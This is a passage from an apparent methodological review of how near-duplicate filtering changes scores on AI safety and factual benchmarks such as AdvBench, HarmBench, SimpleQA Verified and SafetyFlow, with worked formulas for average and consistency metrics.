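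SemDeDup keeps the item farthest from the centre of its cluster, on the hypothesis that harder examples are more useful for training. Slyman and colleagues note that choosing the item at random works about as well. That result concerns the accuracy of models trained on the filtered data, so the choice may still matter in a test set.

Their experiments show that the choice can affect groups of people unequally. They trained image models on the full LAION-400M and on a half-sized version filtered with SemDeDup. Filtering barely changed general accuracy but widened the gaps in performance between genders, while the effects for skin tone and age were mixed. They then changed the rule for choosing which image to keep. The new rule uses a list of 110 descriptions of people. For each set of near-duplicates, it finds the description least represented among the images already kept from that cluster,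 then keeps the image that best matches it. Models trained on the result were fairer than the SemDeDup models in nearly all the cases studied. A rule for filtering prompts could similarly delete mostly dialect or non-native phrasing, though an experiment on images can't show how large that effect would be.

Other builders keep the most descriptive member of each group. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, started with short phrases naming something harmful, such as "making a bomb" and "bomb construction". When two phrases were too similar, it dropped the less descriptive one. This rule probably favours explicit requests over vague ones, and explicit requests may be easier for models to recognise and refuse. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for training and testing safety filters, similarly keeps the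 highest-quality image in each group.

Lee and colleagues expanded each phrase into three fuller descriptions, then filtered again. A new description that was too similar to an existing one could still replace it if the swap made coverage of the original phrases more even. This protects rare topics, but it means that whether a prompt is kept depends on what else is in the pool at that moment.

A builder can also keep the prompts that are hardest for current models. For one part of SALAD-Bench, Li and colleagues generated about 240,000 disguised versions of harmful questions, tested them on a set of models, and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe responses from the largest share of the models. This step was separate from removing near-duplicates, but using the same rule to choose prompts within a group would bias the failure rate in the same way. The rate would reflect the worst wordings found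 for those models rather than the wordings people typically use, and different wordings might be hard for a newer model.

Singh and colleagues show how much such selection can change a result. They tested three reference models on each new version of a problem and treated the version as possibly too easy if the models agreed. At a medium setting, they kept the versions on which the models agreed only if their similarity to the original was between 0.4 and 0.6, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 3 to 12 percent relative to the original problems, depending on which of three datasets they altered. At the strictest setting, they discarded every version on which the reference models agreed, and the average fall across models reached about 28 percent. They left the reference models out of the main evaluation, which prevents the most direct form of bias, but problems that are hard for one model are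 often hard for others.

### Published thresholds

Builders publish widely varying thresholds and rarely explain why they chose a particular number. A dash in the table marks information missing from the filter's description.

| Dataset | Source | Similarity measure | Threshold | Kept item | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSAFE | Lee and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | 0.80 | more descriptive phrase | – |
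| GSM-SEM | Singh and colleagues | cosine of word counts | 0.85 | first accepted | – |
| SafeAtlas-VL | Wang and colleagues | CLIP image embeddings | 0.95 | highest-quality image | – |
| Medical questions | Hosseini and colleagues | text-embedding-3-large embeddings | 0.75 | medoid | tried several values and inspected the groups |
| SALAD-Bench | Li and colleagues | Sentence-BERT embeddings with hashing | – | – | – |
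| Chain of Risk prompts | Li and colleagues | Jaccard overlap with MinHash | – | – | – |

The *Chain of Risk* study justifies filtering on the grounds that repeated prompts and lightly edited attack templates could give some sources too much weight. That reason doesn't determine how similar two prompts must be before one is removed.

The 0.85 threshold in GSM-SEM applies to word counts and the 0.80 in UniSAFE applies to embeddings, so the higher value is not necessarily stricter. Measured by word counts, the "cancel" prompt from the gym example has a similarity of 0.86 to the "library" prompt and 0.46 to the "end" prompt. The GSM-SEM filter would therefore delete the "library" prompt, which is a separate request, and keep the "end" prompt, which is a paraphrase. This suits GSM-SEM, which aims for problems that read differently, but it would work poorly for removing repeated intents from a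 safety test.

The length of the text matters too, because changing one word alters a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Lee and colleagues first applied their threshold to phrases of a few words, while Hosseini and colleagues applied theirs to whole questions.

Filtering also does not prevent near-duplicates among prompts that the builder adds afterwards. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the original SALAD-Bench questions, then produced the 240,000 disguised versions from about 4,000 of those questions. They selected 5,000 of these versions, so some must share an original question.

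### Equal numbers from different models

Cao found that different embedding models produce scores in different ranges. This happens because developers train the models to rank related texts above unrelated ones, and a model can do this well whether its scores spread over most of the scale or are all close to the top.

*CREDENCE* shows how much the choice of embedding model can change similarity scores. It scores a list of factual claims against a reference list by matching each claim to its closest counterpart and averaging the cosine similarities. Over 35,200 examples, replacing the BGE-large embedding model with MiniLM lowered the score by 3.8 points on average, and replacing it with E5-base raised it by 5.3 points. The systems under test nearly always ranked in the same order under all three models. But a filter uses the absolute score, so the nine-point difference between MiniLM and E5-base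 could move many pairs across a fixed threshold.

In another experiment on 100 examples, *CREDENCE* replaced BGE-large with E5-base in the software that checks and repairs lists of claims. The share of lists that passed the checks, including one for near-duplicates, fell from 90 to 45 percent. The quality of the final lists, scored separately, did not change. The paper attributes the fall to a shift in calibration, meaning that the thresholds no longer suited the scores.

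*CREDENCE*, however, found that the share of repeated claims changed by at most 0.4 percentage points when recalculated with MiniLM. MiniLM tends to give lower similarity scores, which would reduce the share, but the share was mostly below 5 percent already and had little room to fall. It could change much more in a dataset with many pairs near the threshold.

The threshold value also depends on the similarity formula. Some software uses Tanimoto similarity, which for embeddings of length 1 equals c / (2 − c), where c is the cosine similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.92 therefore selects the same pairs as a Tanimoto threshold of about 0.85.

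### How the measured redundancy depends on the threshold

*CREDENCE* also varies the threshold while keeping the embedding model the same. Its repetition rate is the share of claims in a list that the software flags as near-duplicates of another claim. The software uses a threshold of 0.92, and the paper recalculates the rate for 8,400 lists at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the repetition rate by 10 to 11 percentage points. Many of the extra pairs were about the same subject but made different claims, such as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927". Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowered the rate by 2 to 3 points, because the software missed some real rewordings.

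The paper describes 0.92 as being in a flat part of the curve, between the tested values of 0.90 and 0.95. But the rate on the news dataset was only about 2 to 4 percent at 0.92, so a fall of two to three percentage points would remove most of it. A statement such as "4 percent of this dataset is redundant" therefore means little without the threshold and the embedding model.

A sweep like this shows how many pairs each threshold flags, but not how many of them are real repeats. *CREDENCE* reports a manual check of 200 flagged pairs, in which 71.6 percent were true duplicates, 26.2 percent near-paraphrases, 2.0 percent borderline and 0.1 percent false positives. These percentages can't all come from 200 pairs, since 0.1 percent of 200 is a fifth of a pair. They are at best a rough guide. The check covered only pairs above the threshold, so it couldn't show how many repeats the filter missed.

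### Calibrating a threshold on labelled pairs

To calibrate a threshold, a builder labels pairs from the whole range of similarities, including those well below the expected threshold. Two people judge each pair independently, for example by asking whether one response would satisfy both users. The builder then estimates precision and recall for each possible threshold. Precision is the share of pairs above the threshold that have the same intent, and recall is the share of all same-intent pairs that lie above it.

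Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts and the builder labels 50 pairs from each of four bands:

| Similarity | Pairs in the dataset | Same intent, of 50 labelled | Estimated same-intent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 100 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 35 | 210 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 4,000 | 2 | 160 |

The last column totals 766 same-intent pairs. At a threshold of 0.95, precision is 96 percent but recall is only 13 percent. At 0.90, precision is 77 percent and recall is 40 percent. At 0.85, precision is 43 percent and recall is 79 percent.

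The builder has to weight each band's results by the number of pairs in the band. Pooling the 150 labelled pairs above 0.85 would give a precision of 65 percent instead of 43, because the lowest of those bands contains most of the pairs but has only a third of the labels. The recall figures are optimistic because they leave out the other 494,100 pairs, which score below 0.80. If one in a thousand of those had the same intent, the filter would miss another 494 pairs, and a sample of 50 would probably contain none of them.

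No threshold in this example separates repeats from distinct requests, so the choice depends on which error does more harm. A builder who wants to keep distinct requests would choose 0.95 and tolerate repeats. One mainly worried about double counting might choose 0.85 and have a person review each proposed deletion.

A threshold with high precision on pairs can still produce bad groups. Under the connected-groups rule, a single wrong link between two groups of five paraphrases merges them, and one of the two intents disappears from the filtered set. The builder should therefore read the groups after setting the threshold, as Hosseini and colleagues did. The threshold is also worth checking on newly labelled pairs, because Frias's audit found that repairs that worked on one set of texts failed on the next.

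## Repeated requests in safety datasets and their effect on average scores

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has a great many repeats, so a near-duplicate filter removes many of its entries. The repeats distort a model's average score only if the model handles them differently from the other requests.

### Where the repeats in AdvBench come from

AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 520 harmful instructions. To create them, Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 examples by hand, then repeatedly showed an "uncensored" language model five of these, drawn at random, and asked it for ten more. Because every round drew on the same 50 examples, the model probably generated similar requests repeatedly.

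In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) counted 24 prompts about bombs, which they describe as slight variations of one question, 19 that mention insider trading and 17 that mention a government database. Together these make up about 11.5 percent of the dataset. The counts are based on keywords, so they are only a guide to the size of each group, since two prompts about insider trading could ask for different things.

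Researchers still score models on the full AdvBench list. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses all 520 prompts, while *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a subset of 50 that the developers of PAIR chose to avoid near-duplicates. Both papers report results on AdvBench, but a request that appears in 24 prompts in the full list may appear in only one in the subset.

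### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition in AdvBench and in the 200 standard text prompts of HarmBench, another common safety test. They embedded each prompt with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of prompts in each dataset. At each of several thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99, they counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached the threshold. For comparison, they ran the same check on random samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

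| Dataset | Threshold | Prompts with a match | Same-sized GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | 0.85 | about 89% | about 6% |
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | 0.95 | over 45% | – |
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | 0.99 | over 11% | – |
| HarmBench, 200 prompts | 0.85 | 16% | 3.5% |

The samples had to be the same size as the safety datasets because a prompt in a larger set is more likely to match another. Each AdvBench prompt is compared with 519 others and each HarmBench prompt with 199. This is why the two GSM8K samples differ, although both contain the same kind of problem.

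The share of prompts with a match is larger than the share a filter would delete. If two prompts match only each other, both count as duplicated, but the filter deletes one. At a threshold of 0.85, about 57 AdvBench prompts have no match, and a filter would keep those plus at least one prompt from every group of matching prompts.

GSM8K is an imperfect baseline because two mathematics problems can require the same calculation but use different stories, so a low rate of matches doesn't show that the problems test different skills. In AdvBench, different requests may match because many prompts open with the same words, such as a request for step-by-step instructions. Golchin and Wetter recognised that shared openings could raise all the similarity scores, and they chose their embedding model partly to limit this. Some of the matches may still come from the shared wording rather than the requests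 themselves.

### How many separate requests AdvBench contains

After the audit, Golchin and Wetter filtered AdvBench for their own experiments. They used a threshold of 0.90 and kept one random prompt from each group, which left 207 prompts. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had already used automated comparison and manual review to count the distinct harmful behaviours in AdvBench, and found only 58.

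| Version of AdvBench | Number |
|---|---|
| Full list | 520 prompts |
| One prompt per group at a similarity of 0.90 | 207 prompts |
| Distinct behaviours, by automated and manual comparison | 58 behaviours |
| Subset chosen to avoid near-duplicates | 50 prompts |

If 58 is the right count, 462 of the 520 prompts are surplus. The filter removed about two thirds of the surplus prompts and left 149 of them, so the filtered list still averages more than three prompts per behaviour. But a behaviour may be broader than an intent. A dataset builder could treat a tutorial on identity theft and a script for a phone call that steals someone's details as one behaviour or as two requests. The right count depends on that decision as much as on the similarity score.

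*HarmLevelBench* (2024), which introduces a rival test set, criticises the 50-prompt version of the list for having only about one query per topic, which makes its results more susceptible to noise. With 50 prompts, one changed response moves the score by two percentage points. The full list has several prompts for many topics, which averages out some of the noise from wording. It does much less to reduce noise from the choice of topics, because it covers few more topics than the short version.

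### Why HarmBench lost no prompts at 0.90

Golchin and Wetter applied the same 0.90 threshold to HarmBench and report keeping all 200 prompts, even though 32 of them (16 percent) had a match at a threshold of 0.85. Both results can be correct only if none of those 32 prompts has a match scoring above 0.90.

Another sentence in the audit seems to conflict with this: HarmBench needs a threshold of 0.90 to reach 85 percent uniqueness. This could mean that about 30 prompts still have a match at 0.90, or only that 0.90 was the next threshold the audit tested after 0.85, where the dataset was 84 percent unique. In the second case, the figure at 0.90 could be anywhere from 85 to 100 percent.

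Golchin and Wetter did use 200 HarmBench prompts, since every attack success rate they report for HarmBench is a multiple of 0.5 percent, or one prompt in 200. Either no pair of these prompts has a similarity above 0.90, or they did not filter HarmBench the way they filtered AdvBench. They don't explain which. Recomputing the similarities on the public dataset would show whether any pair exceeds 0.90.

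Mazeika and colleagues describe every behaviour in HarmBench as unique. If they are right, the 32 prompts with a match at 0.85 only look alike, and a filter at that threshold would delete distinct requests. They also left out rewordings on purpose. They think studying different phrasings of a request is informative, but they treat rephrasing as something an attacker does to a prompt rather than as part of the test set.

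### When repetition changes an average

Suppose a test contains k intents. Intent i has m_i prompts, and the model fails on a share p_i of them. A test normally reports the average over prompts:

Σ m_i p_i / Σ m_i

The average over intents counts each intent once, whatever its number of prompts:

Σ p_i / k

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by k turns it into the mean of m × p divided by the mean of m. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

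average over prompts − average over intents = Cov(m, p) / mean(m)

The covariance is positive if the model tends to fail more on intents with many prompts, and negative if it tends to fail less on them. If failure has no linear relationship with group size, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal, however many repeats the dataset contains.

Suppose a test has 100 intents with one prompt for each, and a model fails on ten, for a failure rate of 10 percent. If the builder then adds 100 copies of a single request, the rate falls to 5 percent (10 of 200) if the model always refuses that request, or rises to 55 percent (110 of 200) if it always fails on it.

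| | Mean of m | Cov(m, p) | Difference | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Copies of a refused request | 2 | −0.10 | −5 points | 5% |
| Copies of a failing request | 2 | 0.90 | +45 points | 55% |

The two errors differ in size because the model refuses most requests, so copying a rare failure changes the score much more than copying another refusal. If the builder picked the request at random, the measured failure rate would have a 90 percent chance of being 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of being 55 percent. These outcomes average 10 percent, which is the original rate. Random repetition therefore doesn't make the model look safer or less safe on average, but it makes the score much less dependable, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in this example.

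The formula can also be written with r, the correlation between group size and failure rate, and s, the standard deviation:

difference = r × (s_m / mean(m)) × s_p

Repetition does not change the average if any of the three factors is zero. The middle factor is zero when every group has the same size, as in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals that adds the same set of rewordings to each request. The last factor is zero when the model has the same failure rate on every intent, for example because it refuses everything.

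Models fail on different requests, so the same repeats can raise one model's average failure rate and lower another's. Suppose a dataset has one prompt for each of 100 intents, and model A fails on 10 of them while model B fails on 12. The dataset's builder then adds 20 copies of a request that A fails on and B refuses. A's failure rate rises to 30 in 120, or 25 percent, while B's falls to 12 in 120, or 10 percent. A now has the higher failure rate per prompt, although it still fails on fewer intents than B.

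A filter introduces a second source of change, because it doesn't average over the prompts in a group but keeps one of them. Let x_i be 1 if the model fails on the kept prompt from group i, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average over prompts − filtered score = Cov(m, p) / mean(m) + mean(p − x)

The last term is zero on average if the builder chooses which prompt to keep at random. If the builder keeps the prompts that models tend to fail on, the term is usually negative and the filtered failure rate is too high. The groups in this formula are the ones the filter creates, so if the filter merges two intents, they count as one in the filtered score.

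### Whether the repeated requests are easier to refuse

Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates inflate safety scores. This happens only if models refuse the repeated requests more reliably than the others. Their results don't test the claim because they give scores for the 207 AdvBench prompts left after filtering but not for all 520.

The models' scores on the 207 remaining prompts limit how large the effect could be. GPT-4o failed on none of them. If it would also have refused the deleted copies, its failure rate on the full list would be zero too, so repetition would not have inflated its score. Grok 4 failed on 37, or 17.9 percent. Its failure rate on the full list of 520 would be 7.1 percent (37 prompts) if it refused every deleted copy and 67.3 percent (350 prompts) if it failed on every one. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the number of duplicates alone can't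 narrow the range.

These bounds assume that a model treats all the prompts in a group alike. Golchin and Wetter found that models complied far more often after the requests were reworded to sound less alarming, so the assumption may fail even for prompts with the same intent.

The keyword counts from AdvBench allow a rougher estimate for particular topics. If bombs, insider trading and government databases are three of the 58 behaviours that Mazeika and colleagues counted, a model that failed on only those three would have a failure rate of 11.5 percent by prompt and 5.2 percent by behaviour. A model that refused those three and failed on everything else would have failure rates of 88.5 percent and 94.8 percent. Counting by prompt therefore overstates the first model's failure rate by about six points and understates the second's by about the same amount.

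Repeated requests could raise or lower average safety scores. Bomb-making requests are an obvious target for refusal training, which supports the claim that repetition inflates scores. But the phrases that Golchin and Wetter found most often in the two datasets also include "fake news", and models don't always refuse requests for false information as readily. Mazeika and colleagues attacked models with a range of methods. Their attacks on Llama 2 and the GPT models succeeded most often in the misinformation category, while those on the Baichuan 2 and Starling families succeeded most often in the category of chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A dataset that repeats both bomb-making and fake-news requests could therefore inflate one model's safety score and deflate another's.

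The clearest case of inflation comes from combining AdvBench with another dataset. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a small language model alone and with Jev, a separate model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful. They used all 520 AdvBench prompts and the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and reported a rate for each dataset and a pooled rate. The last column below is the unweighted average of the two datasets' rates.

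| Set-up | AdvBench answered | XSTest unsafe answered | Pooled | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67.1% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| Jev blocks harmful prompts | 0.4% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Jev blocks the worst prompts and checks some responses | 0.6% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 9.5% |

AdvBench supplies 72 percent of the prompts, and the system is less likely to answer them than the rest, so the pooled rate is the lower of the two averages in every row. If Cognetti and Krishnamachari had first cut AdvBench to 207 prompts and its answer rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate in the last row would have risen from 5.6 to about 9.4 percent, and the safety system would have looked considerably worse without any change in its behaviour.

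Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average harmfulness score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts, so the more repetitive dataset was also easier for a safety filter to recognise. This fits the claim that repetition inflates average scores, but a comparison of two datasets cannot show whether the repeated requests within AdvBench are easier than the rest. The answer rates also overstate the harm somewhat, because any response without a refusal phrase counted as an answer. When one of the researchers read 40 such responses from the model alone, six were safe.

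Repetition can also distort a small sample from a dataset. Golchin and Wetter warn that researchers who draw a subset of AdvBench may get several prompts from one group, and that a request the model handles well can then dominate the sample. A request the model handles badly could dominate just as easily, so researchers can't know in advance whether this noise will raise or lower the average score.

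### Scores at each step of SimpleQA Verified

The direct evidence on how an average score changes during filtering comes from factual questions. While building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues recorded the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. They used an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly.

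| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Embedding filter, threshold 0.77 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| TF-IDF filter with manual review above 0.40 | 2,664 | 54.4 |

These steps removed 1,662 questions, or 38 percent of the dataset, and the score fell by only 0.7 points. The first step, which accounts for most of the deletions, removed questions that cited the same web page as another question, without measuring similarity. The two similarity filters together removed 431 questions and raised the score by 0.1 points. If F1 behaved like a plain average, the removed questions would have scored about 56, close to the score of the questions that stayed.

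The fall of 0.7 points combines the effect of removing repeats with the effect of how Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep, which makes it harder to infer a covariance near zero. They wanted the finished test to be hard. From each set of questions that shared a source, they picked one at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, or from the whole set if there were none. They also favoured difficult questions in the two similarity steps. These choices would tend to lower the score, whatever the effect of removing repeats. If they lowered it by 2 points, for example, removing repeats must have raised it by 1.3.

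In the final step of the same project, Haas and colleagues cut the dataset from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by discarding ones that all the leading models answered correctly, and the F1 score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. Removing these 73 easy questions moved the score four times as far as removing 1,662 questions that shared a source or looked alike. Haas and colleagues also allowed a range of acceptable values for numerical answers, which raised the score by 1.9 points without removing any questions.

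The result may not carry over to safety tests. Many similar questions in SimpleQA have different answers, as with the Colombian municipalities, so a model's success rate within a group of similar questions can easily be close to its overall average. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse most of the others, so each group's failure rate in a safety test is more likely to be near 0 or 1. That makes s_p larger, so the same uneven repetition can move the average further. The step-by-step scores also cover only one model, and the same deletions could have changed another model's score by more.

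### The closest evidence from a safety benchmark

No safety benchmark found so far reports models' average scores before and after near-duplicate filtering. The closest is *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which automated the construction of a safety test. Its software gathered about two million harmful texts from existing benchmarks, websites and language models. It then produced reworded and translated versions, removed near-duplicates, and discarded prompts that drew no unsafe response from any model in a random set. The finished test has 23,446 prompts.

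Zhu and colleagues filtered near-duplicates with a small Qwen3 embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.75. The language model that ran the software tended to choose 0.90 by itself, which they thought left too many repeats. At 0.75, they found that around 30 percent of the prompts in each of four existing safety benchmarks were redundant, rising to 40 percent in AIR-Bench. One likely cause is that benchmark builders borrow from each other. SALAD-Bench, for instance, includes prompts from two earlier collections.

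Zhu and colleagues rebuilt their test several times with one or more steps switched off. They report the gap in safety rate (the share of responses that are not harmful) between the safest and least safe models. Three pairs of versions differ only in whether the software removed near-duplicates.

| Other steps | Prompts without filter | Prompts with filter | Gap without filter | Gap with filter |
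|---|---|---|---|---|
| All included | 46,534 | 23,446 | 27.56 points | 33.37 points |
| No rewording or translation | 37,386 | 21,368 | 24.97 points | 31.97 points |
| No newly generated prompts | 38,978 | 19,885 | 21.84 points | 31.13 points |

In all three pairs, removing near-duplicates widened the gap between the safest and least safe models, by between 5.8 and 9.3 points. So the filter changed safety test scores by different amounts for different models. One possible explanation, based on the covariance formula, is that these models behaved more alike on the repeated prompts, which made the gap smaller before filtering. However, each rebuild also went through the difficulty step, and the random set of models used in that step may have varied, which could have caused some of the change.

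The gap between the safest and least safe models doesn't show which way the averages moved, so it can't confirm that duplicates make models look safer. It would widen by six points if the safest model's score rose by six, if the least safe model's score fell by six, or if both scores fell but the least safe model's fell by six more. Zhu and colleagues also calculate a safety rate for each of seven broad categories and then average the seven rates. A heavily repeated request can therefore distort its own category's rate, but it can't give that category more weight than the others.

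Removing prompts can affect the ranking of models less than their average scores, because every score can rise or fall without changing the order. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, selected the prompts that best distinguished between models on six safety benchmarks. Where this selection closely reproduced a benchmark's full ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.90, it cut the cost by at least 80 percent. They chose prompts for the information they gave about each model, which a near-duplicate filter doesn't consider, so a filter that removed as many prompts might not preserve the ranking.

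In SafetyFlow, rewording and translation added 9,148 prompts to the finished test without the near-duplicate filter, but only 2,078 with it. The filter appears to have reduced this increase by more than three quarters. Zhu and colleagues had introduced the rewordings to make the test more varied, using different tones and speakers such as a teacher or a gambler. It is unclear from the counts whether the filter deleted the new versions or the originals, but either way the finished test has fewer requests that appear in several wordings.

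## What filtering does to a consistency score

A consistency score depends on which wordings of each request a filter keeps, and how many. Deleting wordings at random lowers some scores, leaves others the same on average, and makes others impossible to calculate. Real filters delete wordings based on similarity, so their effect is harder to predict.

### Ways to score consistency

Suppose, as before, that a test has k intents. Intent i has m_i wordings, and the model fails on f_i of them. Depending on the test, a failure may be unsafe compliance, an over-refusal or a wrong answer.

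| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any-wording failure rate | (intents with f_i ≥ 1) / k |
| All-wordings accuracy | (intents with f_i = 0) / k |
| Share of intents with mixed outcomes | (intents with 0 < f_i < m_i) / k |
| Pairwise agreement | average over intents of (pairs of wordings with the same outcome) / (m_i(m_i − 1) / 2) |

The any-wording failure rate and the all-wordings accuracy always add up to 1. The any-wording failure rate equals the share of intents with mixed outcomes plus the share on which every wording fails. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends, uses a set of five wordings for each request. It reports that 21.4 percent of the sets drew only unsafe responses and 25.4 percent drew both safe and unsafe ones, so the any-wording failure rate was 46.8 percent. Testing one random wording from each set would give an expected failure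 rate between 26.5 and 41.7 percent, depending on how many wordings failed in the mixed sets.

The formula for pairwise agreement follows *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), which counts two outputs as consistent if the distance between them is below a chosen limit. With pass-or-fail labels, two outputs agree if they have the same label. An intent with a single wording has no pairs, so its agreement is zero divided by zero.

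Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, define "union coverage" as the share of harmful prompts on which at least one setting of an automated attack succeeds. It is the any-wording failure rate with attack settings in place of wordings. They compare it with the success rate of the best single setting. The same comparison works for wordings if each one belongs to a style, such as formal or casual, that recurs across intents. Suppose 20 of 100 intents each fail in exactly one style. If that style is always formal, the formal failure rate and the union are both 20 percent. If five styles account for four failures each, the highest failure rate for any one style is 4 percent, while the union is still 20 percent. The 16-point gap shows that testing any one style would miss most of the failures. A filter that keeps a different style for each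 intent makes this comparison impossible, because no style is then tested on every intent.

Maple and colleagues also define a variant sensitivity measure, which is the best success rate minus the mean, divided by the best. It is 0.8 if all 20 failures belong to the formal style and 0 if they are split equally among the five styles. The measure can therefore be low even when the gap between the best variant and the union is large.

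"Flip rate" has several meanings. In *PSF-Med*, which tests models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) define a question as flipped if the answer to any paraphrase differs from the answer to the original. If the original counts as one of the wordings, this flip rate is the share of intents with mixed answers. Their main results instead give the share of individual paraphrases that change the answer. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take only the questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording, and count how often it errs on one paraphrase, or on at least one of five. Faghih and colleagues compare the outcome on the original with the majority outcome across all the wordings.

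These definitions can give very different numbers for the same responses. Suppose a model is tested on 100 intents with five wordings each. It fails on one wording for each of 20 intents and gets every other wording right. In four of those 20, the failing wording is the original.

| Definition of the flip rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which any rewording changes the outcome | 20 / 100 | 20% |
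| Individual rewordings that change the outcome | 32 / 400 | 8% |
| Questions correct at first on which any rewording fails | 16 / 96 | 16.7% |
| Questions correct at first on which the majority fails | 0 / 96 | 0% |

The choice may matter less for ranking models. On a sample of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan also calculated the share of all paraphrase pairs that received different answers. This share correlated at 0.94 with their flip rate and put the models in the same order.

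### Deleting wordings at random

The expected scores below assume that a filter deletes wordings at random from the same 100 intents and leaves each intent with the same number of wordings.

| Wordings kept per intent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Any-wording failure rate | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| All-wordings accuracy | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
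| Intents with mixed outcomes | 0% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Pairwise agreement | undefined | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The average failure rate is 4% before filtering (20 in 500 prompts), and its expected value is still 4% with one wording per intent (4 in 100). But the any-wording failure rate falls with every deletion. A tester with one wording per intent would find about four of the 20 intents on which the model can fail, and could not tell that those four have other wordings that succeed.

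Pairwise agreement, by contrast, has the same expected value after random deletion. Each of the 20 intents with a failing wording has ten pairs of wordings, and the four pairs that include the failing wording disagree. Agreement is therefore 0.6 for these intents, 1 for the other 80, and 0.92 on average. Random deletion leaves a random sample of the pairs, so the average becomes noisier but is still expected to be 0.92. With two wordings left per intent, its standard deviation is about 0.022. If only one wording is left, there are no pairs to compare, and a program that counted a lone prompt as agreeing with itself would report 1.00.

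The loss depends on how many wordings fail. If an intent has m wordings, f of which fail, and r random ones remain, the chance that at least one failing wording remains is

1 − C(m − f, r) / C(m, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five wordings and one failure, the chance is 20 percent for one remaining wording and 40 percent for two. With two failures, it is 40 and 70 percent. Deletion therefore hides a failure most effectively when only an unusual wording triggers it.

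The number of rewordings can change which of two models looks more robust. Yu and colleagues reworded factual questions from a set called SimpleQuestions. With one rewording per question, Llama 3.1 8B got wrong 23.7 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 got 32.9 percent wrong. With five rewordings, Llama erred at least once on 56.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3 on 46.4 percent. DeepSeek-V3 erred more often but on fewer separate questions, so the extra rewordings added fewer new questions to the ones it got wrong. A filter that cut this test from five rewordings to one would make Llama look more robust. The rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because Yu and colleagues had trained the model that wrote the rewordings to provoke wrong answers. Each rate also covers only the questions that model first answered correctly, so the two models' question sets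 differ.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) added up to five paraphrases to each benchmark question, one at a time. The share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with each addition. That share could not have risen, because another wording can never turn a mixed set of answers into a uniform one. More informatively, adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that the number of wordings mattered more than the specific wordings.

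### Filtering a whole dataset

A near-duplicate filter run over a whole dataset removes the pairs that a consistency score needs, starting with the most similar. Suppose each of the 100 intents has four nearly identical wordings and one distinctive wording. The filter keeps the distinctive wording and one of the other four, chosen at random. The scores then depend on which kind of wording the model fails on.

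| | All five wordings | Two left, failing wording distinctive | Two left, failing wording a near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 4% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Any-wording failure rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Filtering makes the model look less consistent if it fails on the distinctive wordings, because the filter then deletes only successes. If the model fails on near-copies instead, the filter deletes three quarters of the failures.

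Filters also leave different numbers of wordings for different intents. Suppose a filter reduces 70 of the 80 stable intents to one prompt each and changes nothing else. Pairwise agreement then covers only the 30 intents that still have pairs, and it falls from 0.92 to 0.73. If the filter instead reduced the 20 mixed intents to one prompt each, agreement would rise to 1.00. A tester who reports agreement after filtering should also report how many intents the score covers.

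### Whether disagreement grows with distance

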